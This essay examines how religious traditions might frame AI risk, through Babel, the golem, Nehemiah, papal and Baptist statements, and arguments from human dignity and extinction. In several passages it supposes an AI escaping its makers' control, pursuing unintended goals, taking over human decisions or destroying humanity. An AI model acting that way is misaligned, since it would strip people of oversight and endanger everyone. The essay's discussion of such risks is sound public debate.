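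The third reading has the weakest basis in Genesis, which mentions no accident, but the clearest victim. In Sefaria's *Pirkei D’Rabbi Eliezer, Horev 24*, the builders carry bricks up the east side of the tower and come down on the west. They ignore a man who falls to his death, but stop work and weep when a brick falls. Scholars edited the collection in about the eighth or ninth century, according to Sefaria's *Pirkei DeRabbi Eliezer*. The familiar detail that a brick took a year to replace appears in *Legends of the Jews*, Louis Ginzberg's modern retelling, which Sefaria excerpts.

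The dead worker is easy to picture, and the people who stepped over him are to blame. A campaigner could use the story to make demands about wages, safety or dismissals, and Leo is concerned with the hidden workers AI depends on. But the story does not cover AI risk, because a company could treat every worker well and still build something it could not control.

Polonetsky and Tene find a closer parallel to the danger of AI in God's response to Babel, the confusion of languages, than in the builders' sin. In a midrash cited by the medieval commentator Rashi, a builder asks for an axe after the languages have changed, his partner hands him a shovel, and he attacks the partner in a rage. Polonetsky and Tene compare this with a future in which AI systems design and run institutions that people cannot follow. They write that nobody could explain the bond market to an ant, and that humans might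 become the ants. They accept that an AI might also pursue goals nobody intended, but consider this loss of understanding the most underrated risk.

### Hubris and "playing God"

"Hubris" has become the usual word for the builders' fault, but in Athenian law it was an offence against a person, which any citizen could prosecute. Aristotle defined it in the *Rhetoric* as shaming someone for the pleasure of feeling superior. Poets used the word more widely. In Aeschylus's *Persians*, the ghost of King Darius blames the Persian army's defeat on the hubris of his son Xerxes, who had tried to chain the sacred strait of the Hellespont like a slave. The modern English word is closer to this second sense, in which mortals overstep their limits and the gods ruin them.

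In Babel, unlike in such stories, a whole population acts by agreement, and the builders lose their project and their common language but not their lives. Human power is also less of a trespass in Genesis than in Greek tragedy, since God made people in his image and gave them dominion. Middleton notes that the builders' "let us make" repeats the words God uses when he creates humanity, and suggests that in building they may be imitating their maker as he intended. He adds that becoming like God is far from simply good in the Eden story, so not every imitation is proper.

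Accusing someone of "playing God" means saying that they have made a decision that belongs to God. In June 1980, just after the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium, the general secretaries of the main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic umbrella bodies in the United States made this charge in a letter to President Carter about genetic engineering. A presidential commission examined the charge and reported in *Splicing Life* (1982) that the religious thinkers it consulted did not consider altering genes wrong in itself. The commission then asked what the consequences would be and who would control the work. The phrase had helped to get the government's attention, but it gave the commission no way to separate permitted from forbidden research, since a doctor who revives a drowned child also intervenes in life and death.

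The charge makes more sense when the decision affects people who have not agreed to it. An engineer who believes a system has some chance of killing everyone and trains it anyway is choosing on behalf of billions. A listener who does not believe in God can object that the engineer has no authority to make that choice.

### Babel or Jerusalem

Palladium reports that two days after his election, Leo described AI as a new challenge to human dignity, justice and labour, and compared his task with that of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* had addressed industrial workers. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of that letter, and The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’* gives its publication date as 25 May. Popes normally leave the presentation to a cardinal, but Leo did it himself, with Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, seated beside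 him. Palladium argues that the comparison with 1891 is a stretch, because the earlier letter was far more forceful and much of the new one justifies the Church's right to speak on AI at all.

The first sentence presents a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and humanity live together. Leo develops the contrast in paragraphs 7 to 10 and returns to it in paragraphs 129 and 184-185. His Babel combines the three readings. He describes it as an effort that "arises from self-affirmation" and "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency" (quoted in Del Brocco, 2026, *In ‘Magnifica Humanitas,’ Pope Leo proposes synodality to the whole world*). Del Brocco also finds the concentration of power in Leo's image. Leo calls the temptation to build in this way the "Babel syndrome".

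The other city is Jerusalem. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court in the fifth century BC, got the king's permission to rebuild its ruined walls. Because both of Leo's images are building sites, he can condemn Babel without condemning construction. This fits his view that technology is not evil in itself but is not neutral either. Pope Francis had explained why it is not neutral in *Laudato si'*, where he wrote that technical products shape how people live, often in line with the interests of powerful groups. For example, if a video service is designed to keep children watching, a parent can use it well only by working against that design.

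Leo therefore does not want to leave the matter to engineers who try to give machines good values. Palladium quotes him on "alignment", the technical effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He argues that alignment is not enough unless people can also openly discuss which ethical frameworks the machines receive and judge them by shared standards of social justice. Del Brocco reads the encyclical as recommending synodality, the Catholic practice of listening widely before deciding, to the whole world.

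The Book of Nehemiah describes the rebuilding of Jerusalem's wall and includes much that is missing from the Babel story in Genesis 11. Its third chapter lists who rebuilt each section. Priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers and a man working with his daughters all take part, many of them building opposite their own houses. In the fifth chapter, poor families complain that richer Jews have taken their fields and children as security for loans. Nehemiah makes the lenders swear to give the property back, which is very close to what the jubilee campaigners wanted from creditors. The project has a limited purpose, its builders finish in fifty-two days, and its leader listens to the people it is hurting.

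Nehemiah is a less comfortable model in other respects. He tells his opponents that they have no share in Jerusalem, and later he attacks Jews who have married foreign women. His people rebuild one nation's defences, whereas Leo addresses all of humanity. A wall is also a familiar object that stays where its builders put it. The book is useful for organising a project, but not for deciding whether a new kind of thing is too dangerous to make.

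### The golem

Jewish tradition has another story about a made thing, the golem, which can move. The word appears once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where it means the speaker's unformed body as God saw it before birth. Opponents of abortion quote this psalm. The Talmud (Sanhedrin 38b) uses the word for Adam in the hours before God gave him a soul.

Later in the same part of the Talmud, in Sanhedrin 65b, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that a colleague has made him and tells him to return to dust. The Talmud gives the episode as evidence of what righteous people could do, and does not condemn Rava. Two other scholars in the passage regularly study the laws of creation on the eve of the Sabbath, make a calf and eat it.

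Medieval writers were more nervous. In a thirteenth-century version, the prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man with the words "The Lord God is truth" on his forehead. The man scrapes off the first letter of *emet*, "truth", which leaves *met*, "dead", so the inscription reads "The Lord God is dead". He warns that people who see what the two have made will fall into idolatry, admiring them and forgetting God, and they unmake him at his request.

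The story of a golem that escapes control came later. Seventeenth-century Christian writers reported one about Elijah, a rabbi of Chelm in Poland. His clay servant did the housework but grew every day, until the rabbi could no longer reach the letters on its forehead. He told it to take off his boots and rubbed out one of the letters when it bent down, and the clay collapsed and crushed him. In the nineteenth century, storytellers attached a similar tale to Judah Loew, a famous rabbi of Prague. In that version, Loew forgot to remove the divine name from his golem before the Sabbath, and it ran wild until he pulled the name out.

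In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague. He discussed machines that learn, such as a draughts program that had come to beat the man who wrote it, and machines that might reproduce. He mainly feared that machines would obey without understanding. He compared such machines with the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", whose owner wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. A computer told to win a nuclear war by some fixed definition of victory might likewise sacrifice everything its owners cared about to achieve it. Wiener thought people had to make their purposes exact before starting such a machine, because they might not be able to step in afterwards.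 He also accused some contemporaries of worshipping gadgets to escape responsibility for their decisions.

For AI risk, the golem story gives better answers to the four questions than Babel does. The maker and his neighbours suffer the harm. The maker causes it by animating a servant and failing to switch it off in time, and he would stop the harm by removing the name. In the Chelm story, he can do this only while he can still reach it. A campaigner could turn the story into a demand that companies run no system they cannot reliably shut down, and that outsiders test the shutdown before the system grows more capable.

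The golem, however, has much less authority than Babel as a religious frame. The story of its escape is folklore, so Christians, Muslims and even observant Jews need not accept it. The golem is also stupid and cannot speak, whereas a superintelligence would outwit its maker and might not be tricked, as the golem is, into bending down to take off its maker's boots. The story also supports careful building at least as well as it supports stopping. In Yudl Rosenberg's 1909 version, the rabbi of Prague makes the golem to protect Jews from mobs who accuse them of ritual murder, and the golem succeeds. A government that builds dangerous AI because it fears its enemies could compare itself to that rabbi.

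### What other people can do about the tower

In Genesis, God alone stops the tower, so a reader who takes the story as a pattern might simply wait for him to act again. The story also has no lesson about government oversight, since the builders have no king or neighbours.

Later Jewish writers added people who objected. In the midrash about the brick, Abraham passes the site and curses the builders in God's name. In the *Biblical Antiquities*, a retelling from about the first century AD, the builders ask everyone to contribute a brick, and twelve men, Abraham among them, refuse. Most of them escape to the mountains, but Abraham stays and the builders throw him into a furnace, from which God saves him. An engineer who resigns rather than train a dangerous system could find a precedent there. Refusing to make the brick is a definite act that others can see, although one refusal did not stop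 the tower.

The Bible's clearest case of a government halting a building project involves Jerusalem, the holy city. In Ezra 4, officials warn the Persian king Artaxerxes that Jerusalem has a history of revolt and will stop paying taxes once its walls are up. He orders the work to cease, and the officials hurry to Jerusalem and stop it by force. They call the city dangerous, as people who want to stop AI companies call AI dangerous, and the book of Ezra plainly presents the officials as wrong. The story does not show that such orders are always unjust, but a builder who resents regulators can cite it in support.

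The Babel story also gives no way to tell reckless building from other building. God approves of other large projects, giving the measurements for Noah's ark and filling the craftsman Bezalel with skill to make the tent of worship in the wilderness. The accusation of pride is about the builders' hearts, the accusation of uniformity is about how many of them there are, and the story of the fallen worker is about how they treat one another. A critic who says that an AI system is dangerous therefore needs a further standard, such as evidence that its makers can control it. In Genesis, God does sound alarmed at a growing capability when he says that nothing will now be impossible for the builders, but he responds by removing their ability to cooperate and leaves the finished part of the tower standing.

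### Religious arguments for building

Believers also have reasons to build AI, and Leo accepts one of them in paragraph 111, where he presents invention as a way of sharing in God's work of creation. The idea is old. In a midrash, the Roman governor Tineius Rufus asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or human works are finer. Akiva sets ears of wheat beside loaves of bread and prefers the bread. God supplies the grain, and people are supposed to make something from it. This argument is a strong defense of technology in general, but it does not show that any particular invention is wise, since poison gas is also a human invention.

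The duty to heal is a stronger argument because the people it concerns are already ill. Exodus 21:19 makes a man who injures another pay for his cure, and the Talmud infers from this that doctors may heal. Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code of Jewish law makes healing a duty and says that a doctor who withholds treatment sheds blood. Christians can point to Jesus healing the sick. Francis Bacon made "the relief of man's estate" the purpose of science, and Palladium sets his phrase against the encyclical. Palladium traces the same ambition to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hopes that AI will speed up medicine until people can live as long as they like. On this view, people campaigning to delay AI by ten years should count the patients who would die in the meantime.

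That is a serious loss, and supporters of a halt often have no estimate to weigh against it. The argument is strongest for systems that doctors and biologists could use now. It extends to superintelligence only if the cures require one, and the patients would also die if such a system killed everyone. Karo's code also sets a condition that supports the critics. A doctor must be expert and have the permission of a court, which is something like a licence. If he practises without it, he must pay for any harm he does, however skilled he is.

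The most combative argument comes from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data company Palantir. In September and October 2025 he gave four off-the-record lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and newspapers obtained recordings. Christians have traditionally expected the Antichrist to be a ruler who deceives the world before the end of history. Thiel argued that such a ruler could win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety", a phrase Paul attributes in 1 Thessalonians 5:3 to people about to meet sudden destruction. In Thiel's account, people afraid of nuclear war, climate change or AI would accept a world government strong enough to stop science. He said the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the seventeenth or eighteenth century but would be a Luddite today. He named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky,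 a writer on AI who wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, as examples of the type.

Part of this is an ordinary political worry about enforcement. Somebody would have to watch the world's large data centres and punish anyone who broke a ban, and the Netziv's lookout tower is a fair picture of what could go wrong. But governments have restrained weapons without merging into one state. The nuclear freeze campaign asked two hostile powers to stop building nuclear weapons at the same time and to check on each other, and campaigners can ask the same of countries that build AI.

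Thiel's biblical argument is weaker. The word "antichrist" occurs only in the letters of John, who applies it to people who deny that Jesus is the Christ and says that many have already come. Revelation 13 offers a closer parallel to AI, but it counts against Thiel. In that chapter a beast gives breath to an image so that it can speak, and has those who refuse to worship the image killed. A preacher could use this against AI companies at least as easily as Thiel uses Paul against their critics. Thiel also shares a difficulty with the people he criticizes, because nobody has yet suffered under the world government he fears.

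## The image of God: human dignity as a limit on AI

Critics who use the Babel story against AI companies have to judge the companies' motives, and the companies can deny those motives. The teaching that people bear the image of God is about the people a technology affects, so it might set a limit whatever the builders intend. Genesis 1:26-27 connects the image with rule over the animals, Genesis 9:6 with the ban on murder, and James 3:9 with a warning against cursing people.

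None of these verses explains what the image consists of. The Hebrew word, *tselem*, can also mean the statue of a god. Egyptian and Mesopotamian writers called certain kings the image of a god, whereas Genesis applies the title to all people.

### Reason, relationship or rule

For centuries most Christian theologians followed Aristotle, who had defined human beings as rational animals, and identified the image of God with the intellect. In the twentieth century the Swiss theologians Karl Barth and Emil Brunner located the image in the ability to form relationships. This view has strong support today, according to Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* Middleton, who found no hubris in the Babel story, understands the image as a "royal office or calling" to represent God in the world.

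The reading based on reason is the most vulnerable of the three to advances in AI. If a machine comes to reason as well as people do, a believer who holds this reading must conclude either that the machine bears the image or that reason was never what gave people their worth. The believer could reply that the machine only imitates reasoning, but would need a new way to tell the difference each time the imitation improved. The reading already had trouble explaining how newborn babies and people with advanced dementia bear the image.

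In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Dorobantu (2022) notes that theologians came to read God's image as relationship or rule because evolutionary and cognitive science had made human abilities look less distinctive, and warns that human-level AI could seriously challenge these readings too. They look safer than readings based on ability, because a machine cannot gain God's friendship or an appointment from him by passing tests, but people already confide in chatbots and let software make decisions. Istinatun and al-Haqqi, in *Beyond Capacity-Based Imago Dei*, therefore look for a basis for dignity that does not depend on measurable capacities or on interactions a program can simulate.

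In *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike*, Dorobantu is more hopeful about relationships. He argues that AI's weaknesses suggest that relationships are what make people distinctive, and that a machine with human-level intelligence would probably still be very unlike a human. His guess about the machine is reasonable, but his argument about relationships relies on AI's weaknesses, which keep changing.

The reading based on rule bears most directly on AI risk. An AI that escaped control would take over decisions that Genesis assigns to people. A believer could object to such an AI however intelligent it was, because taking control would not give it the right to rule.

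### What Southern Baptists have declared

In April 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, the Southern Baptists' public policy agency, published twelve articles on AI, with about 65 evangelical leaders as the first signatories. The main prohibitions, quoted in Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), are against using technology to "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God gave to humanity alone, crediting it with human "worth, dignity, or moral agency", and ceding "our moral accountability or responsibilities to any form of AI". The signatories also condemned the use of AI for sexual pleasure and the "manipulative and coercive" use of personal data.

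The ban on usurping human dominion could have led to an argument against building an AI that might escape control. Instead, the signatories wrote in the last article that they did not fear the future, because nothing people make could "supplant humanity as His image-bearers". The two statements are compatible if dominion is an authority that people exercise and the image of God is a standing that God gives them. People could then lose their authority to a machine and keep their standing, though that standing would not stop the machine from killing them.

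Russell Moore, then the commission's president, expressed both attitudes. Christianity Today quotes a commission news release in which he said that no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI. In WORLD's interview *Artificial intelligence and human dignity*, he said he did not believe any machine would make humanity obsolete, because people created in God's image are distinctive. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, praised the statement's theology but thought it weaker on practical issues.

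Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 meeting passed a resolution on AI. The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* (2023) cites a spokesperson for the commission as saying that no national denomination had previously taken a definitive position on the ethics of AI. Such resolutions do not bind Southern Baptists, but a former head of the commission wrote in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that they are a serious sign of the consensus.

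In the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, Southern Baptist Convention delegates treated the image of God as a status that God confers, which avoids the problem with basing it on reason. They expected AI to surpass human ability in particular ways, and held that human worth lies in being image bearers and is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". No advance in AI can refute this claim, but like Chancey's defence of the charge of idolatry, it gives a listener who does not believe in God no reason to agree.

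The practical requests were general enough that a company could agree to all of them without changing a product. Delegates wanted dignity to be central to any regulation, asked leaders in government and industry to use "the utmost care and discernment", and encouraged users never to deceive or exploit others.

Two years later, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention were far more specific about a present harm. In *On Banning Pornography* (2025), they declared that pornography dishonours people made in God's image, many of them coerced or trafficked. They asked Congress and state legislatures to ban its creation and distribution, and urged officials to prepare for AI-generated pornography. They praised the Take It Down Act, a new federal law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-made fakes, and requires websites to remove them within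 48 hours of a valid request. The person in the picture, the person who posted it and the website are all identifiable, so the appeal to God's image here supports a demand that a court can enforce.

None of the eleven resolutions in Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) was specifically about AI. In the closest one, on churches in a digital age, delegates declared that digital tools cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and members.

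### A letter to the president and a letter from the pope

In May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, published an open letter to President Trump. According to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Moore had served on an evangelical board during Trump's first campaign and Rodriguez had spoken at his 2017 inauguration. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, carries the letter on its website as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Other signatories include Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination.

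They wanted developers to build AI quickly for medicine and other practical uses, but to stop short of "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". This is much closer to a demand about AI risk than anything in the Southern Baptist texts. They also wrote that the United States must win the AI race and that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down. They asked Trump for an advisory council, or an existing agency with the same task, that would include people of faith and ethicists. They did not say what the country should do if a rival came close to building the kind of machine they opposed. The letter never mentions the image of God or human dignity.

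In paragraphs 115 to 126 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV criticises transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to free people from limits such as ageing and death. He writes there that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". Christians also hope for a transformed life, in the resurrection, but expect it as a gift from God to everyone he saves, including people who could never have afforded technological enhancement.

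"Surpassed" needs a definition before anyone could check compliance. Machines already surpass people at chess and arithmetic, so they would already violate a ban on surpassing human ability. If the word refers to worth, no machine could break the rule on the Southern Baptists' account. A rule about authority would be more useful, because an inspector could check whether people can still overrule a system and shut it down.

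### The argument from degradation

Many of these statements express a worry about what AI does to the people who use it or have to live with its decisions. As an argument it has five steps:

1. Every person bears God's image and deserves treatment that fits this worth.
2. People live out the image by judging right from wrong, by working, and by loving God and one another.
3. Some uses of AI take these activities away from people or offer an imitation of them.
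4. Those uses treat people as less than they are.
5. Nobody should use AI in those ways.

The third step covers very different cases. A court might let a program decide a prison sentence, a hospital might replace nurses with machines, or a lonely man might choose a chatbot over the company of other people. But washing machines also took work away from people, and few people who had washed clothes by hand thought it an insult. The argument needs a way to tell which losses matter. The 2019 signatories have a workable answer for judgment, which is that a human being must remain accountable for the decision. Drawing a line is much harder for work, and harder still for love, because the lonely man has chosen his chatbot.

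The second step is also compatible with the Southern Baptists' insistence that worth doesn't depend on what people do, though the two seem to conflict. A slave keeps his full worth when his owner takes his labour and his children, and that is why the owner wrongs him.

This argument applies even to AI that its makers control perfectly. It can justify limits on how AI is used, but a company could respect all of them and still go on training a superintelligence.

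### The argument from extinction

A separate argument starts from the wrong of killing:

1. Everyone alive bears God's image, so anyone who kills an innocent person wrongs God as well as the victim.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death unless they agree or there is a strong enough reason, even if they survive.
3. An AI that its makers cannot control might kill everyone.
4. No benefit the makers can offer is a strong enough reason to take that risk with every human life.
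5. Nobody may build such an AI.

Biblical law supports the second step. Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof, so that nobody falls off. Exodus 21:29 is a closer parallel to AI because it concerns an ox, which acts by itself. If the ox has gored people before, and its owner was warned but did not keep it in, the owner is liable to death when it kills someone. The law holds him responsible because he knew the danger and could have confined the animal.

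The third step depends on evidence about AI, which Scripture cannot supply. One objection to the fourth is that societies accept some deaths for the sake of cars and medicines, and that AI may save many patients. But drivers and patients mostly share in the benefits, and a government can change the rules after an accident, which nobody could do after extinction. The argument is therefore convincing if the risk is substantial, but it does not show how small a risk would be acceptable.

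Extinction may also be worse, in religious terms, than the deaths alone. If bearing God's image is an office, extinction would leave nobody on earth to hold it. The American Catholic bishops came close to this idea in their 1983 letter on nuclear weapons, which described theirs as the first generation since Genesis with the power to virtually destroy God's creation.

The 2023 Southern Baptist resolution could support a counter-frame. It declares that God will end the world "in His own time and in His own way", and a believer might infer that no company can do it first. But Southern Baptists do not reason this way about individual deaths. The Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) includes a resolution on assisted suicide that cites Job 14:5, where God sets the length of each person's life, among its reasons for protecting life. God's control over the hour of death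 does not excuse killing, and by the same reasoning his control over the end of the world does not excuse someone who risks killing everybody.

### Which argument the churches make

The religious bodies mostly argue that AI can degrade human beings. The 2019 signatories and the 2023 delegates wrote about responsibility, privacy, deception and profit, and when they discussed humanity's survival, they used the image of God to reassure. Leo's word "replaced" could include extinction, but in those paragraphs he is criticizing the wish to improve on human beings. The Vatican's earlier note on AI ranks existential risk below malicious use.

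Moore and Rodriguez reach a similar conclusion to the argument from extinction, but without its premises. As evidence of the danger, they cite warnings from AI researchers and Sam Altman's remark that AI might plausibly end the world, though with "lots of great companies" along the way. The religious warnings they mention are against a world without work or moral guardrails, which is a worry about degradation rather than extinction.

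One likely reason is that pastors can see people who rely on chatbots or lose their jobs, and have long counselled such people. They have no special knowledge of whether engineers can control a superintelligence. The Catholic bishops were not experts on missiles either, but they took evidence from people who were.

### Dignity on both sides

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that appeals to dignity add nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy. Opposing sides do claim the word. Supporters of assisted suicide call it "death with dignity", while Southern Baptists rejected that phrase as a euphemism in their resolution and used "dignity" for their own position. Similar disputes arise over AI. One old man may feel humiliated when a robot washes him, while another would rather have a robot than a stranger see him naked.

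Some of this disagreement comes from using "dignity" in two senses. Supporters of assisted suicide mean control over one's own life, which illness can take away, while Southern Baptists mean a worth that nobody can lose. Christians who share the second meaning still disagree about policy. The 2026 text on immigration starts from the image of God and supports both humane treatment and lawful deportation, which other Christians oppose, citing the same verse. On AI, the National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* asked Congress not to stop states from regulating the technology, while Moore and Rodriguez were urging the president to win the AI race.

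The argument from extinction avoids most of this difficulty. Killing people without their consent violates both their control over their own lives and the worth they cannot lose, so both sides in the assisted suicide dispute can condemn it. Arguments from dignity also have a wider audience than arguments from idolatry. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights opens with "the inherent dignity" of all members of the human family and does not mention God.

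### Machines with moral standing

The 2019 signatories denied that AI would ever equal human beings in worth. They could not know what people will build in a thousand years, so their claim is about God's choice rather than engineering. Critics can object that the claim settles too early how people should treat a machine that might suffer. Jiménez-Rodríguez compares AI with several interpretations of the image of God and concludes that AI is a *figura hominis*, a figure of the human being, rather than a mere instrument.

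Believers can reply that a creature not made in God's image may still have claims on people. Deuteronomy 25:4 forbids a farmer to muzzle an ox while it treads out the grain. A machine that could suffer might deserve at least as much consideration as the ox, and people could still refuse to let it rule them. The argument from extinction does not rest on any view about machines, since a victim's worth does not depend on what killed him.

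Jewish law has a precedent for the question in a ruling by Zvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi who died in 1718 and was descended from Elijah of Chelm, who according to legend made a golem. Ashkenazi considered whether a golem could count towards the ten men needed for communal prayer. He decided that it could not, because Rabbi Zeira had returned Rava's creature to dust, which a righteous man would not have done if it were murder. To explain why it was not murder, Ashkenazi read Genesis 9:6 as protecting only a human being formed inside another human being. Under this test, a golem would have failed however well it reasoned.

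### Arguments that do without the image

A Jewish argument against extinction can start from Isaiah 45:18, where God forms the earth to be inhabited. The Mishnah applies the verse to a man who is half slave and half free, and so may marry neither a slave nor a free woman. The court makes his master free him, because God made the world for people to have children in it. On this reasoning, human extinction would defeat the earth's purpose, however one interprets the image of God.

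Muslims disagree about a saying of Muhammad that God created Adam in his image, and many avoid any suggestion that God resembles a creature. The Quran gives another basis for human worth when God declares that he has honoured the children of Adam (17:70). Jurists following the eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali also hold that Islamic law protects five things: religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. Protection of the intellect supports the worry that AI will lead people to stop thinking for themselves, and protection of life and offspring supports the case against risking extinction. A legal maxim puts preventing harm before pursuing benefit. This is relevant to the promise that AI will bring cures, but it does not settle the matter, because jurists also accept a small harm for the sake of a much greater good.

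Buddhists do not believe in a creator who made people in his image. Their first precept forbids killing any living being, and they prize human birth as a rare opportunity to reach awakening. They can therefore condemn anyone who risks human extinction, but would find it harder to accept Leo's claim that humanity must never be surpassed. The precept would also protect a computer if a stream of consciousness ever entered it, a possibility the Dalai Lama did not rule out in conversations with scientists published in 1992.

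## Does AI risk lack an identifiable victim and act?

Few churches have used the argument from extinction, although the harm it concerns is far greater than any that the abolitionists or the jubilee campaigners fought. A sceptic would say that it gives a congregation nobody to picture and no deed to condemn. The sceptic's case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A frame moves large numbers of people only if it gives them an identifiable victim, an act that harms the victim and an agent who commits the act.
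2. AI risk has none of these. The catastrophe has not happened, nobody intends it, and thousands of people contribute to the technology.
3. Therefore no frame can do for AI risk what "man-stealing" did for the slave trade.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Keck and Sikkink's work gives the first premise some support, but they described a tendency among successful campaigns, not a requirement for every campaign. The nuclear freeze campaign drew huge crowds even though the war it warned about had not begun, so the word "only" is too strong. It is more plausible that a frame without a victim starts at a serious disadvantage, and psychologists have tested a similar claim.

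### One child or three million

In 1987 the American public sent more than $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a small girl who had fallen into a well in Texas. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, contrast this with the difficulty charities have raising money for thousands of starving children. Psychologists call this difference the identifiable victim effect.

Small and her colleagues ran four experiments on giving to identifiable victims. In the first, an assistant paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others had only figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi.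 People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, compared with $1.17 for people who read the figures.

Half of the participants first read a brief lesson about this tendency to favour individuals over statistics. They gave Rokia only $1.36, and they gave the statistical victims $1.26, which was not noticeably more than the other participants gave. In another experiment, with 159 people, Rokia's story alone raised an average of $2.38, and the same story with the figures added raised $1.43. In the last experiment, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave Rokia less than people who had just written down their feelings about words such as "baby". Neither exercise changed what people gave to the statistical victims.

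These results look discouraging for AI risk campaigners, because their case consists largely of probabilities and step-by-step arguments. An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers is even more relevant to the problem of future victims. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, asked people to help build a house for a needy family. Some read that the charity had already selected the family, and others that it would select one later. People gave significantly more when the charity had already chosen, even though they learned nothing else about the family.

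Later research has weakened these findings considerably. Across 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims, the average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.10 when the appeal described a single victim, and the effect disappeared when the appeal identified a group. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same comparisons, correcting for journals' preference for positive results, and estimated a correlation of 0.002. They also repeated the Rokia experiment online with roughly a thousand people and found no difference between the appeals.

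Maier and colleagues asked people to imagine donating, whereas the participants in Pennsylvania were holding real dollar bills, which is a reason not to dismiss the original result altogether. In another line of research, *Helping one or helping many?*, which combines 41 studies and 13,259 participants, finds that people tend to help less as the group of victims grows. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Its experiments measured support for policies as well as donations and volunteering, and policy support is closer to what a campaign needs than a gift of two dollars.

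The evidence therefore doesn't show that a cause fails without an identifiable victim. A photograph may help some appeals a little. None of these experiments tested a religious message or an invitation to join a movement, so they cannot show how much identifiable victims contributed to the campaigns against slavery or abortion.

People may also care about extinction in particular because, as Small and colleagues note, they respond more strongly to the proportion of a group that a disaster affects than to the absolute number. Ten deaths in a community of 200 cause great concern, while ten among several million seem negligible. Extinction would kill the entire group, which includes every listener. A preacher can ask parents to picture their own children as victims, much as the East German teenagers who wore the ploughshare patch pictured themselves. It is harder to convince parents that their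 children are in danger.

### The template of harm

The psychologist Kurt Gray and several colleagues developed a theory of moral judgment that better supports the sceptic. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, propose that people recognise wrongs using a mental template of two minds, an agent who intends harm and a sufferer who feels it. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, illustrate this with an invented verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers condemn gishing at once without knowing what it is. According to the theory, an act seems more immoral the more closely it fits the template, and it must also break a norm and provoke bad feeling.

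In Schein and Gray's template, the agent can be a company, a government agency or a god, and the sufferer can be an animal or a future generation. The damage may be physical, mental or spiritual. So the theory doesn't exclude AI risk, and it can even cover idolatry, if people who condemn an idolater believe he is damaging his soul.

Critics think this stretches the idea of harm too far. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) object that the theory seems to imply that people find an act immoral only if they think it causes suffering. A believer may condemn idolatry simply because God forbids it. If Gray answers that the believer must perceive some harm, perhaps to God, the theory becomes very hard to refute. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* objects that Gray's template treats an agent and a sufferer as necessary and sufficient for a moral wrong, whereas decades of research suggest that how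 people categorize things changes with context.

Even if the template describes only typical wrongs, AI risk fits it badly, and the problem is more with the intention than with the victim. People blame intended harm much more than accidents. A slave raider meant to seize his captive, but nobody at an AI company is trying to kill everyone, and the companies that train AI systems say they hope to cure diseases and make people richer.

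Campaigners can respond by attacking motives. Gray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blamed a driver who had run a stop sign more if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. This suggests that accusing companies of greed or pride would increase the blame they receive for any accident. The stories of Babel and the golden calf are useful for making that accusation, although a company can still deny the motive.

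The theory also predicts that people who see a sufferer will look for an agent. In a story about AI, the most obvious agent is the machine itself. The Baptist pastor who told his congregation that AI wants to be God cast it as a villain with intentions, which fits the template well. But nobody can make demands of a machine, and an audience focused on it may forget the people who built it.

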